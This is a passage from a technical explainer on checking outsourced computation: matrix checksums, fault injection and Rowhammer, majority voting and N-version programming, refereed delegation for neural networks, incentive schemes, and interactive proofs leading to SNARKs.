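It caught every error in the queries and keys. Xia and colleagues also rescale the gradients so that a flipped bit is more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. With all these protections, both models ended close to their fault-free versions despite the missed errors. The protections added 1.65 percent more time for Llama and 6.76 percent for Qwen.

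Both teams switched off the artificial fault before repeating a step. A real defective chip might make the same mistake again, so repeating a step on the same hardware would probably work less well than it did in the tests.

### Checksums for matrix arithmetic

In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a method that can repair a wrong matrix product without repeating the multiplication. It uses the same rule as Freivalds's check, but with ordinary sums instead of random ones. Like that check, it adds little computation when the matrices are large. The matrices from the earlier example, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], have the product [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

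The checker can work out the product's row and column sums from A and B alone. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must be the row sums of the product. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying the row (4, 6) by B gives the column sums, 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58:

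| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The second row and the second column are both 8 too large, so the error must be where they cross. Subtracting 8 from 58 restores the 50.

As with Freivalds's check, the checker must allow a tolerance for rounding error. The usual formula for the tolerance is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01, where K is the number of products summed to get each entry and u is the relative rounding error of one operation. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives K × u as about 0.0005 in a 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

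Khosla therefore measured the differences in 20,000 correct products and set a tolerance meant to give one false alarm per million products. The check then caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. That is 76 percent, below Khosla's preset target of 90 percent. The check caught none of 600 flips in the least significant digits.

Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits and round only the final sum. Lei and colleagues reduced the rounding problem by taking the checksum before that last rounding, which caught nearly all injected errors of a size that ordinary 16-bit checksums almost always missed.

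More precise checksums won't catch errors outside the matrix multiplication. Ma and colleagues tried 32-bit checksums on their fifteen faulty nodes and missed the corruption on fourteen. They thought the errors were too small to distinguish from rounding error, but Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that most of the faults were in parts of the chips that don't do matrix multiplication. The ByteDance data give this some support, because only four of the 23 faulty GPUs first went wrong in a plain matrix multiplication.

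Fixed checksums, like a Freivalds vector that the worker knows in advance, also miss errors chosen to cancel out. Replacing the product above with [[20, 21], [42, 51]] makes every entry wrong but leaves all four sums unchanged.

### Rowhammer

An attacker can also cause faults in healthy hardware. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so frequently that it disturbs the charges in neighbouring ones. This can flip bits in data that the program has no permission to change, which is especially dangerous when several customers share a machine.

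In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated the attack on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU. They cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to below 1 percent by flipping one bit in the exponent of a single weight. Nvidia advised owners to turn on error-correcting memory, which is optional on that card and corrects single-bit flips.

Error correction makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Altenbernd and colleagues report that the usual codes cannot handle three or more flipped bits in a word. That many seldom flip by accident, but an attacker can search for places where they do. Even a single flip may get through if the error correction fails. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory had changed one bit of a stored number without triggering its error correction, and they noticed only because a repeated calculation gave a different fingerprint.

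## Does running the program more than once settle the matter?

A customer who can't trust one machine can run the program on three and accept the answer that at least two of them return. Unlike Freivalds's check, this works for any program, but it triples the computation.

Suppose each copy gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently of the others. The vote can fail only if at least two copies are wrong. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the correct one, and the probability that all three are wrong is p³. The total is

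3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If each of three copies fails independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least two fail is 0.000298, or about one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single copy. The risk of accepting a wrong answer is usually lower, because two random faults seldom produce the same wrong answer. Majority voting helps only if p is below 1/2, and it needs a reliable voter, which is harder to build from the same faulty parts.

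Suppose a tenth of the faults affect all copies alike, as a defect in the chip's design would. All the copies are then wrong together with probability 0.001, and adding more copies can't bring the error rate below that. With three copies, the independent faults add about 0.00024 to the error rate. The vote is therefore about 8 times as reliable as a single copy, rather than the 34 times predicted by the simple formula.

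### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Copies of one design share its mistakes, so *N-version programming* uses different designs. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, and the system takes a vote among the results. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The case for the method depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

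Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

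Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180. Students at both universities made such mistakes, and Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

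Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's methods for its result. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own study at UCLA had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with quite different faults can still do so. A group led by NASA then tested 20 programs developed by a method much like UCLA's and also found that their failures were not independent, which is strong evidence against blaming the earlier result on careless students.

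In the 1986 experiment, voting still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, it would have fallen to about 0.000001. This difference matters most, and is hardest to measure, in systems that must almost never fail. US aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates.

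AI has made extra versions easy to produce, which has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many shared the same mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

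Taking a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. The other 47 programs averaged 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the versions.

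### Dishonest copies

Copies of a program can agree on a wrong answer because they share a mistake or because dishonest workers collude. If the customer collects the answers and at most f workers are dishonest, running the program on 2f + 1 workers guarantees an honest majority.

More copies are needed when machines must reach agreement by sending messages to one another, with no trusted party to collect the answers. *The Oasis Blockchain Platform* (2020) gives the traditional requirement as 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f dishonest ones. With n machines in total, none can wait for all n answers, because the f dishonest machines may never reply, so each must act after receiving n − f. But the missing answers might be from slow honest machines, in which case f of the answers received could be false. The remaining n − 2f honest answers must outnumber those f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. It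 takes four machines to tolerate one dishonest machine, and ten to tolerate three.

BOINC, a volunteer computing platform developed at the University of California, Berkeley, distributes scientific jobs to home computers. A project can send each job to two volunteers, accept the result if their answers match, and send the job to a third volunteer if they don't. Different kinds of computer may round numbers differently, so a project can also send every copy of a job to machines of the same kind. To save computation, it can duplicate only a random few of the jobs it gives to volunteers with a good record.

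Random assignment makes collusion harder but doesn't prevent it. If one cheat controls a tenth of the accounts, both copies of a job will go to that cheat about once in 100 jobs. Requiring three matching answers reduces this to about once in 1,000. But one person can open many accounts, so a project can't easily tell what share a cheat controls.

A lazy worker may also copy another worker's answer without running the program. The customer then pays for two runs and gets one, and any error in the original answer counts twice. Commitments prevent this. Each worker submits a hash of its answer, its own name and a secret random string, and nobody reveals an answer until all the hashes are in. Without the name, a worker could copy another worker's hash, then copy the answer and random string once they are revealed. Commitments don't help against workers who share their answers privately.

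### Spot checks

The customer can rerun a random sample of jobs instead of duplicating every one. If a worker has faked 1 percent of its jobs, each check has a 99 percent chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and is nearly the same for ten thousand jobs as for a billion. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a worker that fakes a share c of its jobs, the customer needs about 3/c checks, or 3,000 if the share is 0.1 percent.

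If the worker has faked a single job out of a million, a customer who reruns 300 jobs chosen at random will miss it 99.97 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the customer would have to rerun 950,000 jobs. Random audits of language-model services have the same weakness. Spot checks work better against a worker who skips jobs to save electricity, because that worker has to skip many jobs to save much.

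Here too, the worker must commit to all its results before it learns which jobs the customer will check.

### Refereed delegation

If two workers give different answers, at least one is wrong, but the customer's computer may be too weak to run the program and find out which. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a weak checker can settle the dispute by running a single step of the program. They presented this method, *refereed delegation*, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and more fully in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

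Suppose two workers add the numbers from 1 to 8 one at a time, and these are their running totals:

| After step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |
| Worker B | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 37 |

The checker sees only the final answers, 36 and 37. It requests the totals after step 4, and both workers report 10, so their totals must have diverged later. The totals are 21 and 22 after step 6, and 15 and 16 after step 5. The workers therefore disagree about 10 + 5. The checker does this one addition and rejects worker B.

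In a real program, the running total becomes the machine's whole *state*, meaning everything in its memory and registers. This is too large to send, so the workers send hashes of it. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. Both workers run the program from the same starting state. Each builds a Merkle tree over its final state and sends the root. If the two roots match, the checker accepts the answer.
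2. If they differ, the checker asks for the roots at the halfway point. If those match, the disagreement lies in the second half of the run, and otherwise the checker searches the first half.
3. The checker keeps halving the interval until it finds a single step before which the roots match and after which they differ.
4. One worker sends the few words of memory that this step reads or changes, with the hashes that connect them to the agreed root. The checker runs the step, computes the new root and compares it with the worker's claim.

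A program of 10^12 steps takes about 40 rounds, because 2^40 is slightly more than 10^12. The checker never needs to hold the whole memory or run more than one step.

An honest worker always wins such a dispute. All its roots are correct, so the last root both workers agree on is correct, and running the next step from that state must give the honest worker's root. A dishonest worker can lie about any number of midpoints, but this only changes which false step the search finds. The guarantee depends on the hash function, since a worker that could find two states with the same hash could cheat.

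The checker needs only one honest worker to get the right answer, whereas a majority vote needs more honest workers than dishonest ones. If both workers are dishonest and give different answers, the checker rejects one of them and may accept the other's wrong answer. If they give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and the checker accepts it.

Hiring more workers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but a system open to anyone also lets a cheat submit thousands of false claims under different names. If an honest worker had to refute a thousand claims one after another, the delay could be unacceptable. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the disputes as a tournament in which the honest worker's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of false claims, so a thousand claims take about ten rounds.

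### Disputes over neural networks

Refereed delegation needs bitwise reproducible execution. If two honest workers round a sum differently, their hashes will differ, and the search will lead to the step where the rounding differed. The checker will then reject one worker's honest result.

This is a serious problem for neural networks, which usually run on GPUs that add numbers in different orders. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) solves it with a library called RepOps that fixes the order. To multiply two matrices, RepOps computes many entries of the product in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a set sequence. Different GPUs then give identical bits if they follow the same standard for floating-point arithmetic.

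Verde also adapts the search for the disputed step. It first finds the training step where the workers' results began to differ, then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Hashing a large model after every training step would take too long, so workers save only a few checkpoints. When a dispute arises, they rerun the disputed stretch and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the workers repeat less than 6 percent of the training run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the checkpoints take up a few hundred gigabytes.

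The checker then looks at how the two accounts of the disputed operation differ. If the workers disagree about which operation comes next, it consults the customer's description of the model. If they disagree about the inputs, it asks for Merkle proofs that connect the inputs to earlier results. It has to run the operation only if the workers agree on everything except the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

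The main difficulty is making runs reproducible, which slows them down. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, RepOps made a model with a billion parameters 58 percent slower at producing outputs and 67 percent slower at training. On the older T4, training took nearly five times as long. Since at least two workers must run the job, they use more than three times as much A100 time in total as an ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs take about 10,000 times as much computation as the run itself. But RepOps worked only on a single GPU and in a 32-bit format, while developers train large models on thousands of GPUs and mostly in shorter formats.

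*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) allows for rounding differences between honest workers. A worker runs the model with its GPU's normal software and commits to the result. During a set period, anyone may rerun the model and challenge the result if their own differs too much. If someone does, the worker divides the model's operations into groups, and the challenger picks the first group whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance. They repeat this with the chosen group until one operation remains.

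TAO uses two tolerances for that operation. One is a mathematical bound on the largest possible rounding error, which the checker can apply with little computation. The other is based on measurements of how much results vary among real GPUs, and for language models it is 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's final output by adding small errors that stayed within the tolerances. Up to 2.4 percent of their attacks on an 8-billion-parameter language model succeeded against the mathematical bound alone. None succeeded against the measured tolerance, though a better attack might. The measured tolerance also produced no false alarms.

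TAO slowed that model by only 0.3 percent when nobody challenged the result. But it gives up part of the guarantee, because a committee has to apply the tighter tolerance by rerunning the disputed operation and voting. One honest challenger can start a dispute, but deciding a close one correctly requires an honest majority on the committee.

### Who pays for the checking?

In an open system, somebody has to rerun the job before a dispute can begin. If workers never cheat, the people who rerun jobs find nothing and lose money, so they stop, and cheating becomes safe. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) considered it unrealistic to expect anyone in a large public system to keep checking jobs out of loyalty.

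TrueBit's designers considered paying people for each check, but someone could then collect the money and report no errors without looking. A reward for finding errors avoids this problem, but it attracts nobody if errors are very rare. TrueBit therefore plants errors. At random times, it secretly instructs a worker to submit a wrong answer, and it pays a large prize to whoever reports it. If checking a job costs $1 and one job in 1,000 contains a planted error, the prize must be more than $1,000 for checking to be profitable on average.

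Such a large prize gives workers a reason to cheat. A worker told to submit a wrong answer could tip off a friend, who would claim the prize without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner called the attraction of these planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel" and designed much of its payment scheme to protect against it.

Requiring a deposit can deter cheating even if the customer checks only a few jobs. Suppose a worker gains g by faking a job, the customer checks a share c of the jobs, and a worker caught cheating loses a deposit L. Cheating loses money on average if cL is greater than (1 − c)g. If the customer checks 1 percent of the jobs, the deposit must be more than 99 times the gain. That is feasible when the worker saves only the price of some electricity, but perhaps not when a false answer could earn the worker millions of dollars.

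A customer who hires two workers can also offer each of them a reward for exposing the other. If the reward is larger than a worker's share of the gains from cheating, each has a reason to betray the other. This fails if one person secretly owns both machines.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that combines deposits with random checks. All machines that run a given request use the same kind of GPU and the same software versions, so honest runs match byte for byte. A small random group of verifiers can rerun a request at low cost, and anyone who finds a mismatch can bring a formal challenge. A committee then reruns the request, and the original worker loses its deposit unless at least two thirds of the committee confirm its answer. One honest verifier can detect fraud, but the penalty depends on the committee, and the design assumes that honest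 participants hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' deposits.

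## How can a weak computer check any program without running it again?

A customer with only one worker can't rely on votes or disputes. If the program also lacks a shortcut like Freivalds's check, the customer can still ask the worker to prove that it ran the program correctly.

The simplest proof is a *transcript*, a record of every value the program computed. Checking all of it takes about as long as running the program. A spot check would almost certainly miss a single false step, which can change the answer. MIT's *lecture 20* notes that researchers don't believe every T-step computation has a conventional written proof much shorter than T.

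Interactive proofs and related methods encode the transcript of the computation so that a single false step changes nearly all of the encoding. The checker then needs to look at only a few random places in it.

### From a program to equations

The worker and the checker first translate the program into polynomial equations over a finite field, a step called *arithmetization*. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, these equations describe the basic logic gates:

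- z = xy, for "x and y";
- z = x + y − xy, for "x or y";
- z = 1 − x, for "not x".

Each equation holds exactly when the gate's output z is correct. The equation x(x − 1) = 0 ensures that x is 0 or 1, because a product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is.

Any program with a known limit on its running time can be built from such gates, but it may need a huge number of them. The worker can reduce the number by supplying extra values that are hard to compute but easy to check. In Thaler's example, computing 1/b using only additions and multiplications takes many steps, so the worker supplies a number e, which is correct if b × e = 1.

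The same trick works for comparisons. Suppose a program sets y to 1 if a and b differ, and to 0 if they are equal. Two equations are enough, with an extra value m from the worker:

- y = m(a − b);
- (1 − y)(a − b) = 0.

If a equals b, the first equation makes y zero. If they differ, the second makes y one, and the worker can satisfy the first by choosing m = 1/(a − b). With a = 5 and b = 3 in the field of 101 elements, m is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which wraps around to 1.

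Ordinary processor arithmetic is harder to write as field equations, because a 64-bit processor wraps around at 2^64 while the field wraps around at a prime. In a field with more than 2^65 elements, a 64-bit addition becomes a + b = s + 2^64 × c, where c is 0 or 1. More equations are needed to check that s fits in 64 bits, for example by splitting it into separate bits. One machine instruction can therefore require dozens of equations, which is one reason proving a run takes much longer than the run itself.

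After the translation, the claim that program p gives y on input x becomes the claim that the equations have a solution once x and y are filled in. An honest worker's transcript contains such a solution. If y is wrong, no solution exists.

### Why one wrong value changes almost everything

If a polynomial is zero at r, then X − r divides it, and dividing by X − r lowers the degree by one. A polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere therefore has at most d zeros. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree.

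Thaler illustrates the use of this fact with two people who want to know whether their large files are identical. Each treats the characters of the file as the coefficients of a polynomial. One draws a random field element r and sends it to the other, along with the value of the first person's polynomial at r. If the files have a billion characters and differ in just one, the polynomials agree at fewer than a billion points. In a field with about 2^128 elements, the chance of drawing one of those points is less than one in 10^29.

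A similar rule, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, holds for polynomials in several variables. If a polynomial over a field F isn't zero everywhere, and the highest total power in any term is d, then it is zero on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points.

Proofs of computation use this rule on tables of values. Take the four values 0, 3, 1 and 6, and give them the labels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomial

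g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

takes these values at these labels, and it is the only one that does so without raising x or y above the first power. Such a polynomial is called the *multilinear extension* of the table.

Changing the 6 to a 7 makes the extension x + 3xy + 3y, which agrees with g only where x or y is zero. In the field of 101 elements, that is 201 of the 10,201 points. Comparing the two tables at one random entry would miss the change 75 percent of the time, but comparing the extensions at one random point would miss it only 2 percent of the time.

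### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan invented a way to check the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of zeros and ones for its variables. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion combinations, but the checker only exchanges short messages with the worker over 40 rounds and evaluates the polynomial once.

Take g again, in the field of 101 elements. The worker claims that its values at the four labels add up to 10.

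1. The worker adds up over y but leaves x open, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 3. It sends this polynomial. The checker adds its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 7, and gets the claimed 10.
2. The checker draws a random challenge, 5, and sends it. Since 4 × 5 + 3 = 23, the worker is now claiming that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23.
3. The worker sends g(5, Y) = 13Y + 5. The values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 18, which add up to 23.
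4. The checker draws 7. Since 13 × 7 + 5 = 96, the remaining claim is that g(5, 7) = 96. The checker computes 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 + 3 × 7 = 96 and accepts.

Suppose the worker claims that the sum is 11. It can't send 4X + 3, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It needs a different polynomial whose values there add up to 11, such as 5X + 3. The checker would reject any polynomial of degree higher than 1, because the true one has degree at most 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and 5X + 3 meets 4X + 3 only at X = 0. If the challenge is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening, both polynomials give 3, and the worker can answer truthfully from then on without the checker detecting the lie.

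If the challenge is 5, the worker must now claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) is 28, when it is 23. It needs another false line, such as 18Y + 5, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 23, which add up to 28. This line meets the true line, 13Y + 5, only at Y = 0. If the checker draws 7, the worker's line gives 131, which wraps around to 30. The checker computes g(5, 7) = 96 and rejects the claim.

In each of the two rounds, the worker has one chance to hide the lie, which succeeds with probability at most 1/101. The lie therefore goes undetected with probability at most 2/101, however much computing power the worker has. In general, for v variables, each raised to at most the power d, the bound is vd/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. With 40 variables, d = 2 and a field of 2^128 elements, the bound is below 1 in 2^121.

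The honest worker does little more work than it takes to add up the original sum. The number of terms halves in each round, so the total work is only a constant multiple of the first round's.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

The sum-check protocol requires the checker to evaluate g once on its own. If g describes a whole program's run, the checker can't do this evaluation, because g depends on values only the worker has computed. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum solved this problem in 2008 with a protocol now known as GKR. In earlier general protocols, the honest worker also took an impractical amount of time to produce its proof, even for easy computations.

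GKR applies to a program written as a circuit of additions and multiplications, arranged in layers. For example, a circuit that sums the squares of 2^20 numbers uses one layer to square them and twenty more to add them in pairs. Layer 0 holds the output and the last layer holds the input. Each gate has a binary label, and V_i is the multilinear extension of the values in layer i.

The protocol depends on an equation that relates each layer to the one below it:

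V_i(z) = Σ [ A_i(z, b, c) × (V_{i+1}(b) + V_{i+1}(c)) + M_i(z, b, c) × V_{i+1}(b) × V_{i+1}(c) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of labels b and c in the layer below. A_i is the extension of a table that holds 1 where gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 elsewhere. M_i does the same for multiplication. If z is the label of a real gate, all terms but one are zero, and the remaining term equals the gate's output. Neither side contains a power of any of z's variables above the first, so if the two sides agree at every label, they agree everywhere.

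The checker and the worker then proceed as follows:

1. The worker sends the claimed output. The checker treats it as a claim about V_0 at one point.
2. They run the sum-check protocol on the equation above. At the end, the checker needs the values of V_1 at two random points, b* and c*. It asks the worker for them.
3. To avoid checking two claims, the checker considers the straight line through b* and c*. The worker sends a polynomial q that should give V_1 at every point on the line. The checker confirms that q matches the two values, then picks a random point on the line. If q is false, its value there is almost certainly wrong too.
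4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, with one claim about a layer leading to one claim about the layer below.
5. The last claim is about the input. The checker has the input, so it computes the value itself.

GKR checks each layer's extension at random points drawn from the whole field, where one wrong gate changes almost every value of the extension. Thaler warns against reading this as a spot check of one random gate in each layer, which would usually miss a single wrong gate.

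In a circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates each, or about 105 million gates, each layer needs 40 rounds of sum-check. The worker sends three field elements per round, plus 21 per layer for q. At 16 bytes per element, that comes to about 226 kilobytes for the whole circuit. In a field of 2^128 elements, the probability that the weak computer accepts a false output is below one in 2^114.

For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and d layers, the checker's time grows in proportion to n + d log S. The worker's time was originally a large power of S, but researchers have since reduced it to a constant multiple of S. The proof is sound even against a worker with unlimited computing power.

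These bounds hold only for shallow circuits, because the checker does some work for every layer. If each of a program's T steps depends on the one before, translating the program directly gives a circuit about T layers deep, and checking it then takes as long as running it. The method works best for computations that split into many parallel parts.

The circuit must also have a regular pattern. For every layer, the checker has to evaluate A_i and M_i, which describe how the gates connect, without reading the whole circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues require that a program using very little memory can generate the circuit's description. If the circuit has no such pattern, the checker can evaluate A_i and M_i before it knows the input, but this takes at least as long as reading the circuit. It can use the results only once, because reusing them would break soundness.

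If the biologist's program applies the same complicated analysis separately to thousands of genomes, a version of GKR needs this preparation for only one copy of the analysis.

GKR also requires exact arithmetic. Over a finite field, a false polynomial is either right or wrong at a random point, but with rounded numbers it can be almost right, so a dishonest worker could shrink the error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the protocol to rounded complex numbers. They work out the tolerances backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output remains detectable at every step. The number of digits of precision their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

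### Probabilistically checkable proofs

Another approach uses a *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, a written proof that the checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits. The PCP theorem of 1992, with later refinements, implies that three bits are enough. The chance of missing a false proof is still substantial, but the checker can reduce it by repeating the test.

*Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* explains a simple version. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the values in the transcript, and write each equation of the program as eᵢ = 0. The m equations can be combined into one polynomial, such as

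Q(t) = e₁t + e₂t² + … + eₘt^m.

Q is zero everywhere if every equation holds, but at no more than m points if any equation fails. The checker therefore picks a random number τ and tests whether Q(τ) = 0.

The worker has to write down something from which the checker can calculate Q(τ) itself, because a dishonest worker asked for a list of Q's values could send all zeros. Each equation contains only single values zⱼ and products zⱼzₖ, so Q(τ) is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the values and a weighted sum of the products. The worker writes two tables, one for each sum, listing the result for every possible choice of weights. The checker works out the weights for its τ and looks up one entry in each table.

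The checker must also test that each table is a linear function of the weights, so the self-testing and self-correction methods of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld work here too. A further test confirms that both tables come from the same transcript.

These tables are enormous. Even with weights of only 0 and 1, the first table for a transcript of 300 values has 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Later PCPs are only somewhat longer than the transcript, but still too long for the checker to receive.

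In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how the worker can keep the proof instead of sending all of it. The worker builds a Merkle tree over the whole PCP and sends only the root. After receiving the root, the checker chooses which blocks to read, and the worker sends those blocks with the hashes needed to check them against the root. For a PCP of 2^40 blocks, reading 100 blocks requires about 128 kilobytes of hashes.

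### Replacing the checker's coins with a hash

Kilian's method and GKR still need a conversation between the worker and the checker, which is inconvenient if the checker is offline or thousands of people want to check the same result. A saved conversation wouldn't convince anyone else, because the worker and the checker could have agreed on the challenges in advance.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a way to remove the back-and-forth between checker and worker. In both protocols, the checker sends only random numbers. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* replaces each of these with a hash of the claim and everything the worker has sent so far. The worker computes the hashes itself and sends all its messages at once. Anyone can recompute the hashes and run the same tests. In 1994, Silvio Micali used this idea to turn Kilian's method into a proof that the worker can send in a single message.

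Each hash must include the worker's latest message. Suppose the worker in the sum-check example is claiming a false sum of 11 and can predict that the first challenge will be 5. It needs a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11 and whose value at 5 is the correct one, 23. The line 60X + 26 works because 26 + 86 = 112 and 60 × 5 + 26 = 326, which wrap around to 11 and 23. The worker can then answer correctly from then on, and the checker will accept the false sum. If the challenge is a hash of the line, changing the line also changes the challenge. The hash must cover the program and the input for similar reasons, and Thaler reports attacks on systems that left the input out.

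The worker can still try one false message after another until the hash gives a favourable challenge. In a field of 101 elements, this would take about a hundred attempts. A one in 2^60 chance of cheating successfully may be safe enough in a live conversation, because the checker would stop answering after a few failures. It isn't safe in a written proof, because the worker can try 2^60 hashes in private. Thaler notes that computing nearly 2^64 hashes with SHA-1, an older hash function, cost about $45,000 in 2020. Forging a written proof should therefore take at least 2^100 attempts, and preferably 2^128.

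The usual security proof assumes that the hash function is truly random, but no real hash function is. Researchers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure with a random function but insecure with any real hash function. Goldwasser and colleagues considered it highly questionable whether a real function could fully replace a random one.

An alternative method still requires the checker to send one message. It uses *private information retrieval*, a technique for fetching a database entry without revealing which entry. The checker uses this technique to hide its challenges and sends them all at once, and the worker answers each round without seeing the later challenges. This avoids the random function, but only the checker who made the challenges can check the answers.

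### Proofs and arguments

Sum-check, GKR and PCPs are proofs in the strict sense. Kilian's method and the Fiat–Shamir transform depend on hashes, so they give only arguments.

| Method | A false claim fails against | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-check and GKR | any worker | the worker can't predict the challenges |
| PCP | any worker | the worker can't change the proof after the questions |
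| Kilian's method | workers with limited computing power | nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Fiat–Shamir | workers with limited computing power | the hash is as unpredictable as a random function |

If the worker supplies extra values, as in the examples of division and comparison, GKR treats them as part of the input, so the checker has to read them all. For a long program, they are about as long as the transcript. ZKProof (2020) reports strong evidence that no interactive proof can in general be shorter than these values. An argument can be shorter because the worker only has to commit to them.

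### How to build a SNARK

A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, combines these parts. Many current designs work like this:

1. A compiler turns the program into equations.
2. The worker runs the program, writes the transcript as a polynomial and commits to it.
3. A protocol such as sum-check reduces the claim that all the equations hold to a claim about the committed polynomial at one random point.
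4. The worker reveals the value at that point, with a short proof that it matches the commitment.
5. Hashes replace the checker's challenges throughout.

Steps 2 and 4 need a *polynomial commitment*. A plain Merkle tree over the polynomial's values isn't enough, because the worker could fill it with numbers that don't come from any polynomial of low degree. Some schemes therefore add a random test of the degree and rely only on hashes. Others rely on the difficulty of algebraic problems such as the discrete logarithm. These schemes can have very short proofs, but a large quantum computer could break them. Some also need a *trusted setup*, in which somebody generates a secret number and then destroys it. Anyone who kept the number could prove false statements.

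In the first practical SNARKs, someone encrypts the questions, which specify the places to be read in a PCP, during a setup phase. The worker then computes the answers without learning which places they are. The same encrypted questions can be reused for every later run of that program. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* points out that everyone who relies on such a proof must trust whoever made the questions.

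The "knowledge" in "argument of knowledge" matters when the claim is about something the worker has. Suppose Alice has published the hash of a password and wants to show that she was the one who published it. An argument of knowledge shows that she has an input with this hash. Proving only that such an input exists wouldn't be enough, since one probably exists for every possible hash.

### From SNARKs to zkVMs

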